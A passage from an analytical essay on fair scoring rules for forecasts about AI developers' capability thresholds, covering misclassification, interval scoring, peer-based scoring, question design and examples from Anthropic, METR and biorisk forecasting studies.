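This is one equation with three unknowns. Suppose a developer designates 59% of its models. Perhaps 20% have crossed, and the developer raises false alarms about half of the rest. Or perhaps 60% have crossed, and it makes only 5% errors of either kind. Both stories produce a designation rate of 59%, but they lead to opposite rankings:

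| Assumption | A's corrected average | B's corrected average |
|---|---|---|
| 20% crossed, e0 = 0.50, e1 = 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 60% crossed, e0 = 0.05, e1 = 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

More designations wouldn't help, because the count would be the same under both explanations. Someone has to determine, for at least some models, whether they have crossed the threshold. The meteorological paper *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* assumes either gold-standard data or expert opinion for this. For weapons thresholds, gold-standard data would mean large trials with novices on a sample of designated and cleared models. Expert opinion is cheaper, but relying on it reopens the dispute about how many models have crossed.

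*Replication Markets* (2020) applies surrogate scoring to predictions about whether scientific findings will replicate. It likewise describes finding a stand-in with known error rates as the remaining challenge, and it estimates both the stand-in and its error rates from participants' predictions across many questions.

Liu and Chen explain how such an estimate can work. Three people judge each of many cases, and the organiser counts how often one of them says yes, how often two agree on yes and how often all three do. These frequencies determine the average error rates, provided the organiser also knows whether most cases are truly yes or truly no. Without that information, the organiser could not tell honest reports from reports by people who all reversed their answers in a world where the truth was reversed too. On data from a forecasting competition, the resulting scores came close to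 participants' true average Brier scores.

The method requires people's errors to be independent given the true outcome. But threshold forecasters mostly read the same system card and designation. If they all mistake a precaution for a finding, their agreement will count as a sign of accuracy. The method also needs far more cases than developers supply.

A more modest use is to check whether a conclusion holds under different assumptions. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (2026) had two temperature datasets that disagreed. It scored forecasts against each one while treating the other as the truth, and used the disagreement to model the error. An organiser of threshold predictions could do something similar with a developer's designation and an outside evaluator's verdict, although an evaluator who relies on the developer's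 data may make the same mistakes. In the 59% example, this check would show that nobody can tell whether A or B is better.

### Scoring the date of a crossing

For a question about when a model will cross, a forecaster can spread her probability over dates. Nobody needs to know the exact day to score her. If L is the date of the last rule-out, R is the date of the first affirmative finding, and F(t) is the probability she gave to a crossing by date t, then

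score = −ln[F(R) − F(L)]

This method applies the logarithmic score to the event that the crossing fell between the developer's last clearance and its finding that a model had crossed the threshold. Suppose the developer clears its best model on 1 March and finds on 1 December that a newer one has crossed. A forecaster who put 15% before March, 60% between the dates and 25% later scores −ln 0.60, or 0.51. One who put 10% before March, 20% between the dates and 70% later gets a worse score of 1.61. The method rewards putting probability in the right period without assuming that the model crossed on the day of the announcement.

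Medical statisticians treat infections the same way when a patient tests negative at one visit and positive at the next. The method assumes that the timing of the visits gives no information about the date of infection except that it falls between them. Visits can follow a fixed schedule or vary for unrelated reasons, but if patients come in because they feel ill, the assumption fails, because the timing is then evidence of when they were infected.

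Developers can easily break this condition. Suppose a model is certain to cross the threshold this year and is equally likely to do so in either half. A developer that tests in June and December, and publishes both results, gives forecasters a reason to state 50% for each half. Now suppose that in June the developer rules out a crossing if the model is below the threshold, but says only that it "cannot rule out" one if the model is above it, and then publishes a definite result in December.

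- If the crossing comes in the second half, the interval runs from June to December, and the forecaster's score depends on the probability she gave to that half.
- If it comes in the first half, the June statement sets no limit. The interval covers the whole year, and everyone scores −ln 1 = 0.

Any probability she puts on the first half can only worsen her score, so her best forecast is 100% for the second half, even though she believes the halves are equally likely. The developer has been truthful throughout, but its caution in June distorts the score.

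If no affirmative finding ever comes, R has no date and the score becomes −ln[1 − F(L)], the logarithmic score for a crossing after the last rule-out or never. In the example, the first forecaster scores 0.16 and the second 0.11, so their order reverses. Someone who predicted that no model would ever cross gets a perfect 0. All three scores are the same whether or not a model really crossed in June.

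An open-ended interval can be acceptable if findings normally follow crossings within a predictable time, because forecasts that were too late will eventually score worse. But for biological weapons, OpenAI's and Anthropic's precautionary designations have left the upper end open for more than a year, and forecasting a late date is always safest while it stays open.

The lower end of the interval can be weak too. If a rule-out is wrong, the true date lies outside the interval. Anthropic's rule-out for Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, was uncertain and may be wrong. Both ends must also refer to the same threshold. If a framework is reworded between the rule-out and the later finding, the two may not bracket the crossing of any one threshold.

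### Scoring forecasters against other people

Organisers can also give up on outcomes and compare each forecast with what other people think. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, designed one such method for questions that nobody can resolve, such as how many deaths a policy prevented. They recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into separate groups, and reward each person for coming close to the median forecast m of another group. A simple version is

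score = (q − m)²

If the other group's median is 35%, A scores 0.02 and B scores 0.30. The idea is that if a forecaster expects the others to be careful and unbiased, her best guess of their median is her own best estimate of the truth.

Karger and colleagues tested this on questions that did have answers. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the outcomes, and another competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for the group scored on outcomes, −0.52 for the group scored on the panel and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each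 person's full range of estimates, the group scored on outcomes did somewhat better than the group scored on the panel, at −0.61 compared with −0.51.

This is good evidence that scoring people against a panel can motivate them about as well as scoring them against real outcomes. But the superforecasters in the panel were competing on real outcomes, so they had a reason to forecast accurately. A panel would not have that reason on a threshold question that never resolves.

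#### What forecasters might converge on

Karger and colleagues illustrate the risk of rewarding agreement with an example in which three people estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if their answers match. All three could do serious modelling and answer 500 million, but they could also skip the work and all answer zero. If everyone knows that one of them always does the work, lazy answers like zero no longer win. The argument assumes that everyone who does the work expects the others who do it to reach the same answer.

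Vaguely worded capability thresholds make that assumption less safe, because the developer's designation is then an obvious answer to converge on. If the other group counts the designation as crossing the threshold and its median rises to 85%, A's score worsens to 0.42 and B's improves to almost zero, although nobody has learned anything new about the model.

Private knowledge is a further difficulty, because a forecaster who has seen an unpublished evaluation has an incentive to ignore it if she thinks the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each person on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the information, a team of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time. A team of nine, the number of people who forecast on Metaculus's public CBRN question, would miss it 39% of the time. The method therefore works worst for specialised questions that few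 people forecast on, where an insider's knowledge would be most useful. Friends on different teams could also agree on their answers in advance, which organisers can discourage by keeping the teams anonymous.

Peer prediction is the broader name for methods that score people by comparing their reports. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes two that try to estimate the score each forecaster would get if the true outcome were known. Surrogate scoring builds a stand-in for the outcome from participants' predictions, estimates its errors, and corrects for them. Proxy scoring uses a stand-in that it assumes is unbiased, such as the average forecast pushed further from 50%. This is in effect fractional resolution, with the crowd setting the value. If the crowd overstates the chance of a crossing by 20 points, the forecaster who overstates it by the same amount gets the best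 score.

Comparing forecasters with their peers is useful when outcomes are known but few. According to *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, the uncertainty of events adds error to any measure of skill based on outcomes. Someone who rightly gives an event a 20% chance will look bad one time in five. A peer comparison removes that luck, but it can't show whether the whole group has misunderstood a designation.

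#### A panel's verdict is not a probability

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute gave LEAP, its large panel of AI experts, slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of panel members would then choose each scenario as the best match. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers objected, it corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose that scenario.

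The two statements can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, she expects 90% of a panel to say so. If it hasn't, she expects 30% to say so anyway, because the developer made a precautionary designation. Her average expectation is

0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 30% = 42% of the panel

Under squared-error scoring, her best answer is 42%, more than twice her probability of a crossing. Under absolute-error scoring, it is 30%, the more likely of the two results. Both answers differ from her 20% probability of a crossing, which is what a reader wants to know. They also differ from her probability that most of the panel will say yes, which is 20% here only because she expects the majority to be right in both cases.

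Nobody can infer a forecaster's belief about the model from the answer either. A second forecaster who believes the chance of a crossing is 42%, and expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, would also answer 42%. The two forecasters' estimates of the chance of a crossing differ by 22 points, but they would get identical scores.

The institute had sensible reasons to ask about the panel's votes. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would make a direct question hard to score, but anyone can count votes. Asking about the panel also keeps a stubborn member's verdict from deciding the result. One of the institute's researchers argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence.

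But correcting the report could not fix errors in the answers. At least one panel member said he had misread the question, and others may have given their own probability of rapid progress without saying so. The 23% may therefore combine predictions of the panel's vote with members' own probabilities of rapid progress, and nobody can determine the proportions. One critic suggested asking members for both, so that the institute could score their predictions of the vote and readers could still see what the experts believed.

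## What a fair scoring rule for outside forecasters would need

A scoring formula can't fix a question that has several possible meanings, so organisers have to settle most of what makes a score fair before anyone forecasts. Forecasters with the same beliefs should expect the same score, and a forecaster with more accurate beliefs about the event should expect a better one. Seven requirements follow, and each has a drawback.

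### A separate question for each event

An organiser should ask separately whether the model has the capability, whether the developer will find that it does, whether the developer will make a precautionary designation, and whether it will switch on the safeguards. Forecaster C, who gave 20% to the capability and 90% to a designation, could then state both numbers instead of compromising on 55%.

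Splitting a question leaves fewer forecasters on each part. Two people had forecast on Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025), which covers two AI research thresholds, and three on Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025), which covers a weapons threshold. An organiser with so few participants could score the questions about what the developer says and does, and save the capability forecasts until there is evidence to score them.

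### Threshold text and version in the question

Each question should quote the threshold in full and give the version and date of the framework it comes from. Otherwise a resolver may have only a label to interpret. For example, the Metaculus question about weapons, which opened in June 2025 and closes in 2036, asks when Anthropic will report that a system has reached "CBRN risk level 4", a name Anthropic has already replaced.

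However, fixed text becomes outdated as developers start testing against newer definitions. Short-term questions reduce this problem, but they can't capture a forecaster's view of the long run.

### A rule for each type of statement

The organiser should state in advance how the resolver will treat a precautionary designation, a determination about the company as a whole, and a determination based on expected progress. For a question about an affirmative finding, a sensible rule is to exclude all three and count only a developer's statement that the evidence shows an existing model has crossed the threshold.

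The rule should count an announcement only if it is about a model that already exists. Excluding hedged announcements, as the rule that kept a Manifold market open after the Opus 4 launch did, isn't enough. In November 2026, Anthropic wrote without hedging that "we have met this threshold", but it was relying on expected progress and named no model. The rule shouldn't require the developer to name the model, though, because a developer could make a real finding about an unreleased model without naming it.

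No organiser can list every type of statement a company might make. Few people writing a question in 2025 would have thought of a threshold that a company could meet through its own expectations. The question therefore needs a default, such as staying open after any statement the rules don't cover. The default will sometimes lead to a bad answer, but at least forecasters will know about it in advance.

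### A clause for revisions

When a developer revises a threshold, the resolver can sometimes still answer the original question by comparing the two texts:

- If every model that meets the new text would also meet the old one, a finding under the new text means yes.
- If every model that meets the old text would also meet the new one, a rule-out under the new text means no.

For example, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its threshold when it replaced CBRN-3 with CB-1. Leaving aside other changes in wording, a finding that a model had reached CB-1 would show that it had also reached CBRN-3. Ruling out CB-1 would not rule out CBRN-3, because the model might still help with a radiological weapon. Neither inference works between OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 definitions of High, because a model could meet either one without meeting the other.

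If a developer removes a threshold while a question about it is still open, the resolver can judge the model against the original text or void the question. The organiser should specify which in the question's rules. For example, the two forecasters on the Metaculus question about AI research expected a report on level 4 in August 2027. The question closes in 2041, but Anthropic's current policy has no such threshold.

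If the clause allows voiding, the organiser should also ask for the probability of a revision. The earlier forecaster believed there was a 30% chance of a crossing, but her best forecast was 18% because a revision would void the question. She would put the chance of a revision at 32%. Readers could then calculate that she saw a 12% chance (0.68 × 18%) of a crossing with the text unrevised. Her overall probability of a crossing must therefore be between 12% and 44%, depending on what she expects if a revision comes. That range is wide, but it keeps readers from mistaking 18% for her overall probability.

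### A named resolver and a standard of proof

The organiser should name a resolver and a substitute before the question opens. The resolver should not work for the developer or forecast on the question, and should publish the reasons for their decision.

Questions about a developer's statements are quick to resolve if the organiser picks the right sources. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write and resolve 1,499 questions on politics, markets and other topics. An expert then resolved 100 of them by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average. Three of the 100 needed voiding, two of them because the allowed sources did not publish the necessary data. A developer may also publish the answer to a threshold question in a source the question doesn't allow, as Anthropic could have done in November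 in its prospectus. The list of allowed sources should include regulatory filings and any other official public document.

Resolving a question about the capability itself takes much longer. METR needed about seven weeks to review one section of Anthropic's February risk report. The resolver also needs a standard of proof. For example, they could answer yes if the probability is 90% or more, answer no if it is 10% or less, and otherwise leave the question unresolved. If the resolver's probabilities are well calibrated, at most 10% of the answers will be wrong. A 50% standard would almost always produce an answer, but up to half of the answers could be wrong.

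A high standard will leave many questions unresolved. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but was unsure whether those models had crossed the threshold for AI research. A resolver with a 90% standard probably could not have answered yes or no, even with METR's access to unpublished data.

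### A date and a probability

Anthropic's warning that it "may imminently meet" the AI research threshold gave no date, so if no declaration had followed, nobody could have said when the warning became wrong. Zinner quotes a similarly undated promise from the system card for Mythos 5.2, "to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration".

A fair scoring rule needs a stated probability as well as a date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that Anthropic's probability for this prediction is unclear, although "we expect" sounds like more than 50%. If the prediction fails, a forecaster who meant 55% should get a Brier score of 0.30 and one who meant 95% should get 0.90.

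The question should also set a later deadline for evidence. The Redwood post forecasts that the prediction will be clearly falsified only by the middle of 2027, and adds that judging it from public evidence could take longer if companies don't quickly release their most powerful systems.

Forecasters who give probabilities for several deadlines should check that the numbers never fall as the deadlines get later. In a December 2025 copy of Manifold's market on when Anthropic would reach ASL-4, the price was 50% for "Before H1 2028" and 48% for "Before H2 2028", although anything that happens before the earlier deadline also happens before the later one. Precise numbers can also exaggerate how much a forecaster knows, since someone with only a vague view still has to pick one. Scoring her over many questions will show whether her numbers are informative.

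### A baseline from the same day

A forecaster may score well only because the question was easy. The forecaster described earlier, who gave 95% to each repeated precaution, had a Brier score of 0.0025. A simple rule that gives 90% to whatever the developer did last time would have scored 0.01, so her forecasts added very little.

The organiser should therefore record a simple baseline forecast on the day each forecaster makes hers, and report the difference:

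skill = baseline's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

If a forecaster's score minus the baseline's score is positive, she beat the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score doesn't change her incentive to be honest, provided her forecast can't affect the baseline. This rules out using the price in a small market where she also trades as the baseline.

Choosing a baseline takes judgement because some types of event are more likely than others. About 29% of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated resolved yes, close to the rate on Metaculus, and a forecaster who gave 30% to all of them would have averaged a score of about 0.21. For capability thresholds, a 30% baseline would be too low for repeated precautionary designations and probably too high for affirmative findings. The organiser should choose a baseline for each type of event and publish it before any results come in.

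The dates have to match because news can change how impressive a forecast is. During the AI 2025 survey, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%. The median forecast for the end of the year was 40%, almost exactly right. A forecast of 40% implied a rise of 38 points if made before o3 but only 16 if made afterwards. Epoch AI reports that the organisers updated some of the survey's reference numbers several weeks after it opened. Their figure for AI companies' annualised revenue, $4.7 billion, relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, though the total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year.

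### The FutureSearch question, split up

FutureSearch's question on Anthropic has a clear deadline of 21 May 2027. A copy from November 2026 gives a probability of 78%. Resolving the question as "yes" requires a formal public statement that a model crosses CB-2, the second cyber tier, or the threshold for automated AI research, "or activation of equivalent next-tier safeguards".

Because of that "or", forecasters with very different beliefs can give the same answer. Suppose forecasters F and G both treat the two events as independent:

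| Forecaster | Safeguards activated | Statement that a model has crossed | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 75% | 12% | 78% |
| G | 20% | 72.5% | 78% |

If Anthropic activates the safeguards and makes no such statement, F and G both get an excellent Brier score of 0.05 on the combined question. On two separate questions, F would average 0.04 and G 0.58.

FutureSearch's reasoning is closer to F's, and it considers safeguards the most likely route to a yes. Anthropic's safety roadmap targets 1 January 2027 for comprehensive monitoring of the company's AI development and 15 January for a framework on the pace of that development. Anthropic's next risk report is due around February.

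An organiser could replace the question with these, all with the same deadline:

| Separate question | Effect of Anthropic's company-level statement of 10 November |
|---|---|
| Will an Anthropic model have the CB-2 or second-tier cyber capability, or will AI research meet the policy's definition of a doubling? | Some evidence about the doubling, but not an answer |
| Will Anthropic state that the evidence shows an existing model has crossed one of the thresholds? | Stays open, because the statement is not about an existing model |
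| Will Anthropic treat an existing model as being at one of them because it can't rule out a crossing? | Stays open, because Anthropic did not give doubt about a model as its reason |
| Will Anthropic confirm that a listed set of safeguards is in operation? | Stays open, but yes becomes more likely because the policy calls for new measures |
| Will Anthropic state that the company as a whole has met the AI research threshold? | Yes, so the question is only useful for forecasts made before that date |

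The first four should each have a separate version for every threshold. Each version needs to name the document its threshold comes from, because the cyber tier is in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and the other two thresholds are in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The question about safeguards should replace "equivalent next-tier" with a list of measures. Anthropic no longer defines its safety levels in advance, so a resolver would have to decide what counts as equivalent. FutureSearch warns that Anthropic might describe new measures as policy updates or progress on its roadmap, without announcing that it has activated anything. The list could include the monitoring Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", which would record critical AI development work and use AI to look for threats. If Anthropic confirmed that this monitoring was running, the resolver could count it whatever Anthropic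 called it. The list would still need to specify how much of the work the monitoring must cover.

Anthropic has become less likely to state whether a particular model crosses its AI research threshold, because it increasingly assesses that threshold for the company as a whole. Google's practice is easier to score. Its model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both critical capability levels (CCLs) for AI research as "CCL not reached", and a resolver could check an entry like that in minutes. FutureSearch gives about a 31% chance that Google will report a crossing by the end of 2027.

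The 78% forecast also lacks a good baseline. Against a baseline of 30%, its skill would be 0.44 if the question resolves yes and −0.52 if it resolves no. Manifold's ASL-4 market priced "Before H1 2027" at 20% in December 2025, but that price was eleven months old by November and covered a differently worded event, so the 58-point gap between it and the forecast is poor evidence of a disagreement.

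### Questions with checkable answers

Organisers can also ask about a measurable proxy for a threshold, such as a benchmark score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that shows the appeal of such questions. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that risk would change under 13 AI capability scenarios.

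The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this result after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025. Scorers could therefore establish that most of the forecasts were too late by about five years or more without interpreting a developer's announcement.

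The experts shouldn't necessarily put the risk at 1.5% now. Most of them thought the scenario they gave that figure for was years away, and some may have imagined faster AI progress in every field, not only on this test. The test also doesn't measure whether a person could do the laboratory work, get the materials or evade safeguards, or whether they would want to cause an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* argues more generally that tests of a model's capabilities don't show how much the overall risk of an attack would rise.

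Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial with novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results came out. These were the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

| Group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
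| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters underestimated AI on the virology test and overestimated it in the trial, so either result alone would give a misleading picture of how they judge AI in biology. The results can both be true because a model that answers difficult written questions may still be of little help to a beginner in the lab.

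The superforecasters came closest on both percentages. But their medians imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' medians imply an increase of only a third, which is nearer to the actual result. The virologists mainly erred by overestimating how many novices would succeed at all. Capability thresholds concern how much a model helps, so scoring the predicted success rates could favour the wrong group. Parry and colleagues also acknowledge that the differences between groups are noisy.

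The trial resembles a real attack more than a written test does, but it still omits a lot. The novices had eight weeks and received all the materials they needed. A real attacker would have to get the materials but could keep trying for longer. The forecasters took some of this into account. They thought that if a later trial found a fivefold improvement, from 5% to 25%, the risk of a large outbreak would slightly more than double, from 0.3% to 0.7%. After learning the actual results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

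To get from a proxy to a threshold, a forecaster needs further probabilities. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that the next model will pass a certain test, a 30% chance that it has the dangerous capability if it passes, and a 5% chance if it fails. Her probability of the capability is

0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 20%

An organiser can use the test result to score the 60%, but not the 30% or the 5%, and much of the disagreement about biological risk is about those two numbers. Proxy questions are still the best way to find out whether someone understands the pace of AI progress, because they resolve often and soon.

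Questions about benchmarks should also specify the test version, which results count and the last date for corrections. In the AI 2025 survey, the result for RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thought newer models from other companies might have done better. Epoch AI also changed the result for a computer-use test from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication.

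### Objections

A fair scoring rule needs separate questions about capabilities and safeguards. Some readers will think that only safeguards matter for policy, so a precautionary designation should count as a yes. The biological-risk study gives this view some support. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at only 0.4% if companies also prevented jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. However, the institute could estimate the effect of these safeguards only because it asked about them separately from the capability. A government deciding whether to require safeguards at a company that has designated nothing also needs to know what the models can do.

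Exact wording rewards people who read rules closely. A forecaster who noticed the words "observe or expect" in Anthropic's policy had an advantage in predicting the November statement, even if she knew little about AI research. Vague wording would reward her for guessing how the resolver thinks, which is no better a test of understanding AI. Organisers can reduce the problem by reporting separate scores for statements, safeguards and proxies, so that readers looking for a forecaster who can judge AI progress can ignore the first two. Still, few capability questions will resolve, so most of a forecaster's record on thresholds will measure how well she predicts what companies will do.

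Independent resolvers are more likely to get access to internal evidence than they were in 2024. In a 2025 review, METR saw the internal evidence that Anthropic had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 was below the ASL-4 autonomy threshold. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR also received internal data for its November study, including benchmark scores for unreleased models.

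Outside evaluators may see evidence that they cannot publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's complaint that the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

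Redacted details can affect the answer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2 in the private version of its August risk report. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded 2. A resolver who had only the public statement that the factor was less than 2 would have been much more confident that the answer was no. Organisers may have to accept a resolver who states a probability and confirms whether redacted evidence affected it, but can't show the rest. METR takes no payment from AI companies for this work, but it isn't completely independent because it relies on them for access and uses their models for free.

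A developer can also influence a question about itself, since it chooses when to publish, what to call its safeguards and how to word its thresholds. There is little reason to think companies make these choices to affect forecasting scores, because lawyers, customers and regulators matter far more to them, but the effect on the score is the same whatever the motive. Organisers can bar the developer's employees from forecasting and resolve safeguard questions using a list of measures instead of the company's labels. For capability questions, an outside resolver limits the developer's influence, but the developer still decides what evidence the resolver sees.
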